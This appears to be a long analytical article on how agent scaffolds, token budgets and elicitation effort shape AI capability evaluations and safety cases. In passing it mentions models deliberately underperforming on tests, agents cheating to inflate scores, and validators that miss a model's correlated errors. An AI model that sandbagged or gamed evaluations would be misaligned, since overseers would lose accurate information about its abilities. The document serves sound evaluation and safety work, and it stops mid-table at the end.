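| Model | Light | Moderate | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
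| Qwen3.5-122B, with extended reasoning | 87.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0% | 58.3% | 4.2% |

All of Gemini's failures under the longer instructions were format errors, perhaps because the instructions encouraged it to explain its work when the task required structured data. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the collapse of the 2B model under strict instructions suggests that weak models do not always benefit from more structure.

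### Why harder tasks can reverse the pattern

Starace found that the strongest Claude model was the most sensitive to its scaffold on GAIA's harder questions. Hu and colleagues saw something similar in programming when they moved from fixing bugs to ProgramBench, where an agent must write a whole program from scratch but can run an existing version to study its behaviour. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. The weaker models also failed to benefit from OpenCode on 54 tasks from GitTaskBench, where agents use existing code for varied practical jobs.

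To find out which parts helped, Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent and ran the two newest models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The table shows the change in score from starting points of 42.9 and 45.1:

| Change to the scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add file-handling tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Add specialist subagents for this task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Add context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
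| Add all the components | +7.37 | +6.21 |
| Replace with OpenCode | +8.80 | +7.34 |

A subagent is a second agent that does part of the job and reports back. Adding subagents helped only when their roles matched the task. The useful ones studied the original program, compared its output with the new version's, and reviewed the result before submission. Subagents with general roles, such as requirements analysis and architecture, lowered the score.

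Records of individual runs suggest that the full scaffold helped Qwen3.7-Max investigate the original program more effectively. In one task, the model ran the program 133 times in mini-SWE-agent and still missed its main functions, so its version passed 25% of the tests. In the full scaffold, it ran the program 43 times and passed 68%. In another task, it ran the program only three times in mini-SWE-agent before it began writing, compared with 45 times in the full scaffold, and the share of tests passed rose from 62% to 75%.

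Strong models can perform worse with a larger scaffold. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, written skills and specialist agents in stages while leaving the model unchanged. Leading agents sometimes failed tasks they had solved before the additions. The largest loss, 34.7% on the benchmark's measure of retained performance, came from adding specialist agents.

ARC-AGI-3 gives a clearer example of a stronger model gaining more points from a scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between queries and compressing its history tripled its score. According to The Decoder, the score reached 38.3%, which implies a gain of about 25 points. When ARC Prize gave the stronger GPT-6 Astra a scaffold with the same two features, its score rose by about 36 points at the highest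 reasoning setting, though the two scaffolds may have differed in other ways.

The Astra results also show how a score ceiling can distort a comparison. At medium reasoning effort, ARC Prize measured 38.6% in the standard scaffold and 98.4% in the fuller one, a gap of 60 points. At maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, a gap of 36 points. Longer reasoning may replace some of the scaffold's work, but the gap was bound to shrink once the standard scaffold's score improved, because the fuller scaffold's score had almost no room to rise.

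### Scaffolds that models improve

Better models can also help to design scaffolds. *Same Weights, Better Agent*, from Engineer's Codex, describes *Self-Harness*, a method in which a model studies records of its own failures and proposes small changes to its scaffold. The system keeps only the changes that pass a regression test, which checks that they haven't broken anything that worked before. MiniMax M2.5 improved from 40.5% to 61.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that weren't used to find the changes, with no change to its weights and no help from a stronger model.

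Other systems search more widely. Haldar's *Meta-Harness* describes one that uses Claude Code to inspect earlier runs and rewrite scaffolds for text classification, mathematics and command-line tasks. Its scaffolds beat the best handmade ones in all three areas. *StarHarness* changes prompts, tools, context handling and other parts to suit a particular business environment. It raised scores on three benchmarks by 20 to 35 points and cut running costs by 17% to 53%.

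These gains are large for automatic changes around a fixed model, but each search fits a scaffold to one kind of work, so its results are a poor guide to how the scaffold would do on other kinds. *Self-Harness* uses held-out tasks to guard against memorising particular problems, but those tasks come from the same benchmark.

Automatically designing scaffolding can help weak or strong models more, depending on what the design process produces. *Harness-Zero* (2026) tested two approaches on the task of working out how to make a molecule from simpler ones. In one, a search produced an improved scaffold program. In the other, a second copy of the model reviewed each step and could replace it, using guidance from a similar search.

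| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Improved program | Reviewing agent with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.0% | 58.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16.0% | 48.0% | 36.0% |

The improved program added 32 points for the weaker Qwen model and 25 for DeepSeek, while the reviewing agent added 20 and 24. As a reviewer, Qwen replaced 66% of the steps it examined, and its edits did more harm than good. Across four models, the reviewing agent did better relative to the improved program as the models got stronger. A scaffold that relies on the model's judgement needs that judgement to be good, but fixed code can compensate for a model's weaknesses.

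### Training a model inside a scaffold

A company can train some of a scaffold's benefit into the model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks inside a scaffold, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. For example, if the scaffold always prompts the model to run tests before submitting code, the model may learn to run them without the prompt. The company can then remove the prompt and keep the benefit.

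Training also teaches the model the scaffold's particular tools and formats. *Finding the Right Fit* describes earlier work with Polar, a system that trains models through existing scaffolds. One model gained only 0.6 points when trained in Qwen Code, its own developer's scaffold, but 22.6 points when trained in Codex, probably because it could already use Qwen Code and had much more room to improve at using Codex.

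The habits can cause problems when the scaffold changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which developers trained a model on successful work from an improved scaffold, then returned it to a simpler one. The model scored 12% on the same kind of chemistry task both before and after training, because it kept requesting tools that the simpler scaffold didn't have and ran out of turns. The benefit transfers only if the training examples use actions that will still be available later.

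Leading models may have a milder version of this problem. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 produce the invented fields that Willison reported in Claude's requests to Pi's edit tool, but older Claude models do not. Armin Ronacher, the developer who noticed this, suspects it happens because Anthropic trained the newer models on Claude Code's own edit tool. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but a general decline in ability is unlikely to be the cause, since the edits themselves are usually correct.

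In Sequoia Capital's *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness*, Harrison Chase of LangChain, which makes software for building agents, recommends customising a scaffold more when the task is unusual. But he advises keeping common functions, such as file editing, close to what the model was trained on. Familiarity from training also complicates Ramp's comparison, because a model that loses points in a generic scaffold may lack useful functions or may just be unfamiliar with the tools.

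### Which parts can disappear

An Anthropic engineer was simplifying a scaffold that builds whole applications. An earlier scaffold had periodically started a fresh agent with notes from the last one, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as it approached its perceived context limit. Opus 4.5 largely avoided finishing early, so the engineer dropped the resets.

The next scaffold had a planner, a builder that worked on one feature at a time, and an evaluator that clicked through the application to look for faults. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer stopped dividing the work into features, and the builder still worked coherently for more than two hours. The engineer kept the planner because the model built simpler applications without it. The engineer also kept the evaluator, but had it check the work at the end instead of after every feature. In a music program, the evaluator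 found that the recording button changed when pressed but didn't record anything.

Anthropic's account is based on one engineer's judgement of a few expensive builds, so it can't show how much each part of the scaffolding contributed on average. It does show why removing parts needs testing. The engineer first cut many parts at once, which reduced performance and made it hard to tell which of them had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. The evaluator was unnecessary for work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but still useful for features at the edge of its ability.

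The parts most likely to fade are those that make up for a weakness in the model:

| Part | Why an agent needs it | Likely change with better models |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing repairs | The model writes malformed requests | Fades, unless the format is unfamiliar |
| Planning prompts and task division | The model loses track of long work | Fades on familiar tasks, may return on harder ones |
| Tests and reviews | Someone has to find out whether the work is right | Less use as guidance, still needed as a check |
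| Tools and data access | The model lacks current or private facts | Remains |
| Permissions | The owner wants to limit what the agent can do | Remains |

leehanchung includes lists of permitted tools among the code that teams are now writing and will mostly delete. That seems unlikely for permissions, because they record what the owner allows, which a model can't determine by becoming more capable. Freehand leaves almost every other decision to the model and has no approval step of its own. According to VibeTested's *Freehand (Microsoft)* (2026), its documentation warns that commands run with the user's permissions and recommends an isolated environment for untrusted code. The restriction has moved outside the scaffold, but someone still has to set it.

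The model also needs access to facts, however good it becomes. It can't determine whether Mei Davis has already received her refund unless it can look up the payment.

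## What a capability evaluation can claim

An agent's score in one scaffold is a lower bound on what its model can do, provided the agent didn't cheat. If the agent completes a task, the model can do that task in at least one scaffold, and failures in other scaffolds don't change that. If the agent fails, the cause may be the model or something the scaffold didn't provide, such as a tool, a second attempt or enough time. For example, a model with no way to look up payments will fail a refund test, however capable it is.

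People who test for dangerous capabilities need a score closer to the upper bound of what a model can do. A model might complete 20% of a set of hacking tasks in a government tester's scaffold and 50% in one that a criminal group built. Evaluators call it elicitation when they try to get a model to perform at its full ability through prompting, scaffolding, extra computation or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would reach. Nobody can measure this gap completely, because someone may later build a better scaffold. Testers can only search for better methods until a large further improvement is unlikely.

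Even a lower bound can be too high. Cheating can inflate it, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, and so can chance. METR (2026) put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so a cautious reader would take 1 hour 49 minutes as the lower bound. The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the test. METR points out that companies can train models on any task a program can grade, so benchmarks made of such tasks may overstate how well models do real work.

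### Five choices and three questions

An evaluator has to choose a scaffold, a budget of tokens and time, a number of attempts, whether to retrain the model, and how much skilled labour to spend. The right choices depend on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Choice | To compare models | To predict a product's performance | To bound misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The same one for every model, or the same several | The one customers will use | The best one found for each model |
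| Budget | The same for every model, over a wide range | What customers will pay and wait for | What an attacker could afford |
| Attempts | The same number, averaged | As many as the product allows | Several, if an attacker could recognise a success |
| Fine-tuning | None beyond the released model | Whatever the product includes | Versions that don't refuse, and any retraining an attacker could do |
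| Skilled labour | Equal effort on each model | The developer's usual effort | As much as a capable attacker would spend |

A developer's own scaffold is the natural choice for predicting how its product will perform. However, it is poorly suited to comparing different companies' models, and an attacker may be able to build a better one.

Predicting a product's performance requires testing for much higher consistency than a typical capability test does. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, and well under 1% of those tasks could contain errors. A 50% time horizon of five hours therefore doesn't mean that a company can hand its five-hour tasks to the agent.

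Fine-tuning matters in misuse tests because companies train models to refuse harmful requests. A refusal lowers the score without showing that the model lacks the ability. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its own agent tests, it found refusals and faulty tool use, among other problems. If the company cooperates, testers can use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. Its results are a fair stand-in for what an attacker might achieve, since AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested.

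A model could also fail on purpose. The institute found that some models could deliberately underperform when prompted to, but it had no evidence that any model released up to October 2025 had done so unprompted.

Skilled labour is the hardest of the five to standardise. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the compute would have. It recommends considering how much skill, expert knowledge and computing power different attackers have. An amateur with a chatbot will get less from a model than a professional team that builds its own scaffold, so evaluators should state which attacker a bound on misuse covers.

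### Budgets and attempts

The token budget is one of the scaffold's stopping rules, and it can matter more than the rest of the design. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual in one simple ReAct scaffold. The scaffold compressed long histories and let the model submit up to 999 answers per run. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the top of its usual range:

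| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

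The last two gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a larger rise on the two programming benchmarks, about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The figures are consistent because many testers already allow far more than 1 million tokens on those benchmarks. A tester who still allowed only 1 million would miss most of the improvement.

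The token budget has the largest effect in hacking tests. AISI estimates that the best current models have an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, so an agent with a fixed budget runs out of tokens on the longest tasks first.

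Small token budgets used to be reasonable because, as AISI explains, earlier models often lost track of their work or couldn't recover from failures, so extra tokens mostly added cost. If a score is still rising at the budget limit, AISI now treats it as a lower bound on capability.

A model may be able to score higher even after its score stops rising with more tokens. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual token budget, but allowing repeated submissions raised the share of good answers by about 14 points, with most of the gain coming within three submissions.

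McFadyen and colleagues also tested the effect of telling the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Whether an evaluation should include the feedback depends on the use it is testing. A hacker usually finds out whether a break-in worked, so a misuse test should probably include it, but a patient asking for medical advice isn't told whether the answer is right.

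The scoring rule raises the same issue. The study counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The higher rate is better evidence of what the model can do, but the lower rates are closer to how often a user would receive a correct answer.

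Newer models gained more from large budgets, mostly because they could solve harder tasks. They also solved the tasks they could solve in a larger share of runs, on every benchmark except HealthBench. This result looks more encouraging than the slight improvement in reliability that Rabanser and colleagues found, but it comes from an easier test, because each run allowed many chances to submit a right answer.

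### The best of several scaffolds

An evaluator might run five scaffolds on the same tasks and report the highest score to get closer to an upper bound. Chance inflates that score. Suppose all five scaffolds are equally good and the agent has a 40% chance of success on each of 50 tasks. With one run per task, each scaffold's score has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the highest of the five will average about 48%. With ten such scaffolds, the highest will average about 51%.

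No scaffold in the example succeeds more than 40% of the time, so the 48% isn't a valid lower bound. If the evaluator chooses a scaffold on one set of tasks and reports its score on another, the reported score will average 40%, because the luck that helped the scaffold get chosen doesn't affect its score on the new tasks.

Repeating the runs would also reduce the effect of luck, but it wouldn't replace the second set of tasks. Evaluators usually adjust the scaffold after studying an agent's failures, and if they overfit it to the first set, the score will stay too high no matter how many times they repeat the runs.

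Scoring the chosen scaffold on new tasks keeps selection bias out of the score, but the evaluator may still not have chosen the best scaffold. Suppose one of the five scaffolds has a true success rate of 50% and the others 40%. If the evaluator ran each scaffold once on each of 50 tasks, they would choose the best one only about 64% of the time, and the average score on the new tasks would be about 46%. With six runs per task, they would choose the best one nearly every time.

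A more extreme method counts a task as solved if any of the five scaffolds solves it. In the original example, this gives 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, even though each scaffold succeeds 40% of the time. This is a sensible estimate for an attacker who can make five attempts and recognise a success, provided the evaluator labels it as a pass@5 score.

### What METR, AISI and the companies do

METR chooses a scaffold on its development tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, for about 1,000 runs in all. Staff check whether the agent had enough tokens, and several people review any run that a program or a colleague has flagged for cheating. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks per model.

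METR still treats its time horizons as lower bounds. Starace notes that in its original study, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for each of two models and much less on the others. Some differences between models in that study may therefore reflect how much work METR put into their scaffolds.

AISI's protocol is a checklist for its own researchers. They should set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test answers from leaking into the design, fix glaring failures, try a range of prompting methods, and report what didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat it. In late 2024, AISI offered a bounty to outsiders for new agent scaffolds, which could find designs that its own staff would miss. It now tests leading models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" below which a low score provides little information. Even so, its *Frontier AI Trends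 Report* acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the ceiling of models' capabilities.

AI companies describe their elicitation in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight companies had disclosed by autumn 2025. Anthropic reported that its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used helpful-only versions of the model, tools, and prompts revised after studying failures. Its hacking tests used flexible token limits and automatic summaries of long histories.

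OpenAI reported 12 attempts per task in GPT-5's hacking tests. It also said it used helpful-only versions of the model, scaffolding and special prompts where relevant, but it didn't say which tests used which method. Readers therefore can't tell how hard OpenAI tried to bring out any particular dangerous capability.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts at hacking tasks and 50 at tests of deceptive behaviour. For tests of machine-learning research, it listed 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Both settings total about 32 hours, so comparing them shows whether many short attempts work better than fewer long ones.

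These disclosures list techniques but don't show how well a company applied them. It would help if companies also published the scores before and after elicitation, along with the labour involved. If a week of work raised a score from 20% to 40%, a second week might well raise it further. A large hidden ability would be less likely if the score stayed at 20% after several weeks of varied attempts.

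### The European rule

The European Union has made elicitation part of its guidance for the most advanced models. The guidance is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Their methods must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. The methods must also match the abilities of likely misusers and the way the company expects people to use the model. Examples include fine-tuning the model and changing the amount of computation, the scaffold, the tools or the prompts.

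The last requirement combines two of the questions in the earlier table. A company needs to test with the strongest elicitation a misuser could manage to match that person's abilities, and under ordinary conditions to match expected use. A single score can't meet both aims unless those conditions coincide, so a company will usually need at least two sets of tests.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lets a company use a less advanced evaluation method if that method conclusively rules out the systemic risk. A model that can't write a working program, for example, probably doesn't need weeks of elicitation to test its hacking ability. This exception is much harder to use for a leading model, because the company needs some idea of how much the model's score would rise with better elicitation before it can conclusively rule out a risk.

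The rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's comparison falls between those dates, so it shows what companies disclosed before the Commission could act against them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all described several of the listed methods. The comparison found no mention of elicitation for most of the other five companies (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba). Companies may have done work they didn't publish, but outsiders couldn't check it.

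METR (2025) has also drafted a sample safety framework based on the Code. It requires state-of-the-art elicitation and adds safety margins in case testers have missed something, so a company would respond to a dangerous capability before its measured score reached the danger level.

### How far published evaluations lag

Most published evaluations receive far less effort than these. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers from 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models on applied work such as medicine, law, education and programming. They used a language model to extract the details, then compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available when the researchers ran their tests.

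The median paper's model scored 10.45 points below the best available model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. This gap grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5.

The size of the lag is uncertain because fewer than one in five papers with accessible full text gave the date of their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead lowers the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. The gap was positive and growing under every delay they tried. The 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score had a median gap of 3.52. That gap may be smaller partly because authors who report dates choose models more carefully, but the headline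 figure could still be a considerable overestimate.

The index measures the choice of model, not the quality of the scaffold. For the scaffold, the audit relies on what authors disclosed, which was very little. Of the full texts on models that could use tools, 5.6% reported whether tools were available to the model. Of those on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Only 1.2% of papers reported every setting that applied to their model.

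Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general. A doctor could read that AI fails at diagnosis when the researchers tested an old model without tools or extended reasoning. But the audit didn't repeat any experiments, so it can't show how many conclusions would change with a better setup. It also found no clear evidence that papers with negative conclusions tested models further behind the best available.

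To illustrate how weak settings might add up, the authors start from a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine downgrades, which lower it to 9.9%. They measured only three of the nine downgrades on that benchmark, and each of those three also included a switch to an older model. The illustration shows that modest losses can compound, but it is poor evidence for how large the total loss would be.

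### Whether simple scaffolds are good enough

In METR's comparison, Claude Code and Codex did no better than METR's own scaffolds. If elaborate products add so little, evaluators may do better to use simple scaffolds and spend the money on larger token budgets, which raised AISI's hacking time horizon sevenfold. Simple scaffolds are also easier for others to reproduce, which is why McFadyen and colleagues kept theirs simple. They present their results as a lower bound on what general methods can achieve.

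Researchers who want several scaffolds reply that nobody knows in advance which models a simple one will suit. Starace found a gap of up to 28 points between scaffolds for a single model and calls scores from one scaffold "scaffold-conditional estimates". In METR's preliminary measurements with its two standard scaffolds, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so a tester who used only one of them might have underestimated one of the models. Such a mistake does little harm in an academic comparison but could do severe harm in a test for dangerous capabilities.

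Trying several scaffolds can be less expensive than it seems. Running five of them on METR's full test set would take about 5,000 runs. Trying all five on a development set of 20 tasks, with six runs per task for each scaffold, would take 600 runs, and running the best one on the full test set would take about 1,000 more. Skilled labour probably costs more than the runs, since someone has to read the failures and work out whether the scaffold caused them.

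A tester can sensibly start with a simple scaffold and a large budget, then decide from the result how much more to do. If the model already performs at the danger level, the tester has the answer, because better elicitation could only raise the score. If the model falls just short, the tester should try several scaffolds, and fine-tuning if a plausible attacker could do it. If it falls far short, further work may add little.

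The margin needed depends on the kind of task. Established scaffolds usually differed by a few points when strong models fixed software bugs, but the gap for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 was 37 points. A margin based on the programming results would have been much too small for ARC-AGI-3. Testers need to estimate the margin from tasks that resemble the danger they are assessing before they use a low score to argue that a model cannot cause harm or to predict what its successors will do.

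## Whether a safety case can rest on the scaffold

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and AI companies are now starting to write them. A scaffold can support or undermine a safety case, depending on what the developer is trying to show.

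In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system couldn't do serious harm even if someone tried to make it. The main evidence is low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, so a better scaffold can defeat the argument by raising those scores. In a reliability argument, the developer claims that the system behaves correctly because the scaffold checks its work. A better scaffold strengthens this argument, but it can be defeated by a weaker scaffold or by a new model whose mistakes the checks don't catch.

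One product may need both arguments. The shop might claim that its refund agent can't break into the payment network, and that the scaffold will stop it from paying the wrong customer. If the developer gives the agent a command line to check its sums, the refunds may become more reliable while the claim about hacking becomes harder to defend.

### An inability argument for hacking

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) details an inability argument for hacking. The developer starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks it into smaller claims until tests can support each one.

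The developer starts with risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest attacks that could do unacceptable harm, because an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

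The template then uses proxy tasks to stand in for the real attack. These are hidden-string challenges like those in AISI's hacking tests. The developer also needs to know how well people of different skill levels do on the same challenges. In the example, the model fails the safety test if it would raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

The developer then runs the tests and needs separate evidence that elicitation was adequate, meaning that a low score reflects the model's limits and not the testers' lack of effort. Goemans and colleagues say this claim could fail if the testers didn't try hard enough or if the model underperformed on purpose. The effort required depends on the attacker. For a sophisticated attacker, the testers should add tools and scaffolds, fine-tune the model, and keep revising until they know of no other change that would predictably bring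 a large improvement.

In the template, a claim counts as true once the evidence supports it, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could attach probabilities, which could change the conclusion a good deal. If an argument depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. One false claim wouldn't necessarily make the model dangerous, but the developer would no longer have shown that it is safe.

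### Leaving room for better scaffolds

Testers can only use scaffolds that already exist. Under the template, they watch public leaderboards for new techniques, but people who find an improvement may keep it secret, and a government may have private data on software flaws that it could use for fine-tuning. To address both problems, Goemans and colleagues propose a conservative threshold, where the developer treats the model as dangerous at a score somewhat below the one at which harm becomes plausible, so that a moderately better scaffold won't make the safety case false.

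They don't specify how large this margin should be. Suppose apprentices solve 50% of the challenges and the model solves 30% in the best scaffold the testers could find. A 20-point gap would probably be enough if scaffolds affected hacking as little as they usually affect bug fixing, but not if they mattered as much as they did on ARC-AGI-3. The developer also can't plan on a smaller margin for the next model, since Starace concludes that the elicitation gap won't necessarily shrink as models improve.

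For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the margin only has to last until the next revision of the safety case. The template includes procedures for updating the case when circumstances change and for taking the model offline in an emergency. The developer could therefore rerun the tests when a much better scaffold appears, and restrict the model if it crosses the threshold. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

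A developer that releases a model's weights loses this option, because anyone can copy the model, fine-tune it and run it in any scaffold, and the developer can neither see this nor stop it. People who use a hosted model can also build their own scaffolds, but their queries pass through the company's servers, where staff can look for misuse and close accounts. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight. Its safety margin has to cover every scaffold that anyone may build for as long as the model is useful to attackers. Tests in today's scaffolds are poor evidence that the margin is large enough, unless the model falls very far short of the danger level.

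### When a model is too capable

Inability arguments suited the models of 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) used one in its sketch of a safety case for a model of that time. The sketch listed dangerous capabilities and the evidence that the model lacked them.

For hacking, at least one company can no longer make this argument about its best models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI believes that Astra, "with the right tools and access", can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI is therefore assessing the model together with its scaffold, so a low score without tools would not count against the finding.

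Once a model crosses such a threshold, the developer has to base its safety case on safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't deploy a model that reaches the lower "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards during development as well. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now rewriting its safety rules. An inability argument can still work for weaker models and for other dangers, but Astra's safety has to depend partly on the programs around it.

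### What gets past the validator

A reliability argument needs an estimate of how often a wrong action gets through. For a single attempt,

P(wrong action goes through) = P(model is wrong) × P(validator misses it, given that the model is wrong)

The last factor depends on how well the validator covers the mistakes this model makes in this job. Developers often test a validator on errors they planted, such as missing card numbers. The validator might catch 99% of those and still miss most refunds for the wrong item.

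The two factors also depend on each other. Suppose the model gets one refund in 100 wrong, and the validator misses one planted error in 100. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of one wrong refund in 10,000. But suppose a third of the model's errors come from an ambiguous sentence in the returns policy, and the validator is a second language model that misreads the sentence in the same way. Then at least one refund in 300 will be wrong, more than 30 times the estimate, even though both components did well when the developer tested them separately.

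Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program independently. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the technique to 1978. The system runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer, on the assumption that different people will make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions of one program. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to Jack Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*, and many versions failed on the same inputs in the same way. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both should fail on only one input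 in a million. Knight and Leveson found so many shared failures that they could reject independence with 99% confidence.

Knight and Leveson limited this conclusion to the program they had studied. Supporters of N-version programming still criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A second version can still help, but teaching material from the University of Washington describes the likely benefit as additive, not multiplicative. This is a good rule for validators too. A second check will probably remove some errors, but the developer can't multiply the two failure rates and use the result in a safety case.

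Shape of Code reports that people are again experimenting with multiple versions of the same program, because language models have made programs so easy to write. Versions written by one model may well have more in common than versions written by 27 people. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, two agents built on the same model failed together about two and a half times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

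### How many successful runs are enough

A developer can avoid assuming independence by testing the complete system and counting the wrong actions that get through. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Runs, all successful | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
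|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Zambelli ran each Forge scenario 50 times. Even if all 50 runs succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. At that rate, a shop that handles 10,000 refunds a month would get nearly 600 of them wrong. With 300 successes in 300 runs, the upper bound falls to 1.0%, or about 100 bad refunds a month. A single failure among the 300 raises it to about 1.6%.

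The formula assumes independent runs, but repeated attempts at the same task usually aren't independent. If the 300 runs are six attempts at each of 50 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, they are worth about 86 independent runs, and the upper bound rises to roughly 3.4%. The developer can't estimate this correlation from a perfect record, because there are no failures to compare. They have to estimate it from other tests or pay for runs on 300 different tasks.

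The bound also applies only to cases like the ones in the test. If the shop starts selling in another country, 300 successes at home are weak evidence about customers whose addresses and consumer rights are different. Dishonest customers are a harder problem, because a request that defeats the validator might turn up once in 100,000 ordinary conversations, but someone who discovers it can send it every day. Random testing will seldom find such requests, so the developer needs people to search for them deliberately.

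The developer can narrow the claim by having the scaffold pass unfamiliar cases to staff. The safety case then covers only the refunds that the agent handles alone, but the developer has to show that the scaffold can recognise unfamiliar cases. That requires a separate test to measure how often the scaffold misses them.

Systems on which lives depend need an impractical number of test runs. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million actions would take about three million runs without a failure. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't establish reliability at this level. Combining several versions doesn't solve the problem, because experiments also can't establish that the versions fail independently at such low rates. An agent that controls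 equipment in a power station might need to be this reliable, but a refund agent doesn't.

### What to retest after a change

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document that developers maintain from the start of a system's development until they retire it. This is demanding for AI agents, whose models and scaffolds change often. The two arguments also need new evidence after different changes:

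| Change | Inability argument | Reliability argument |
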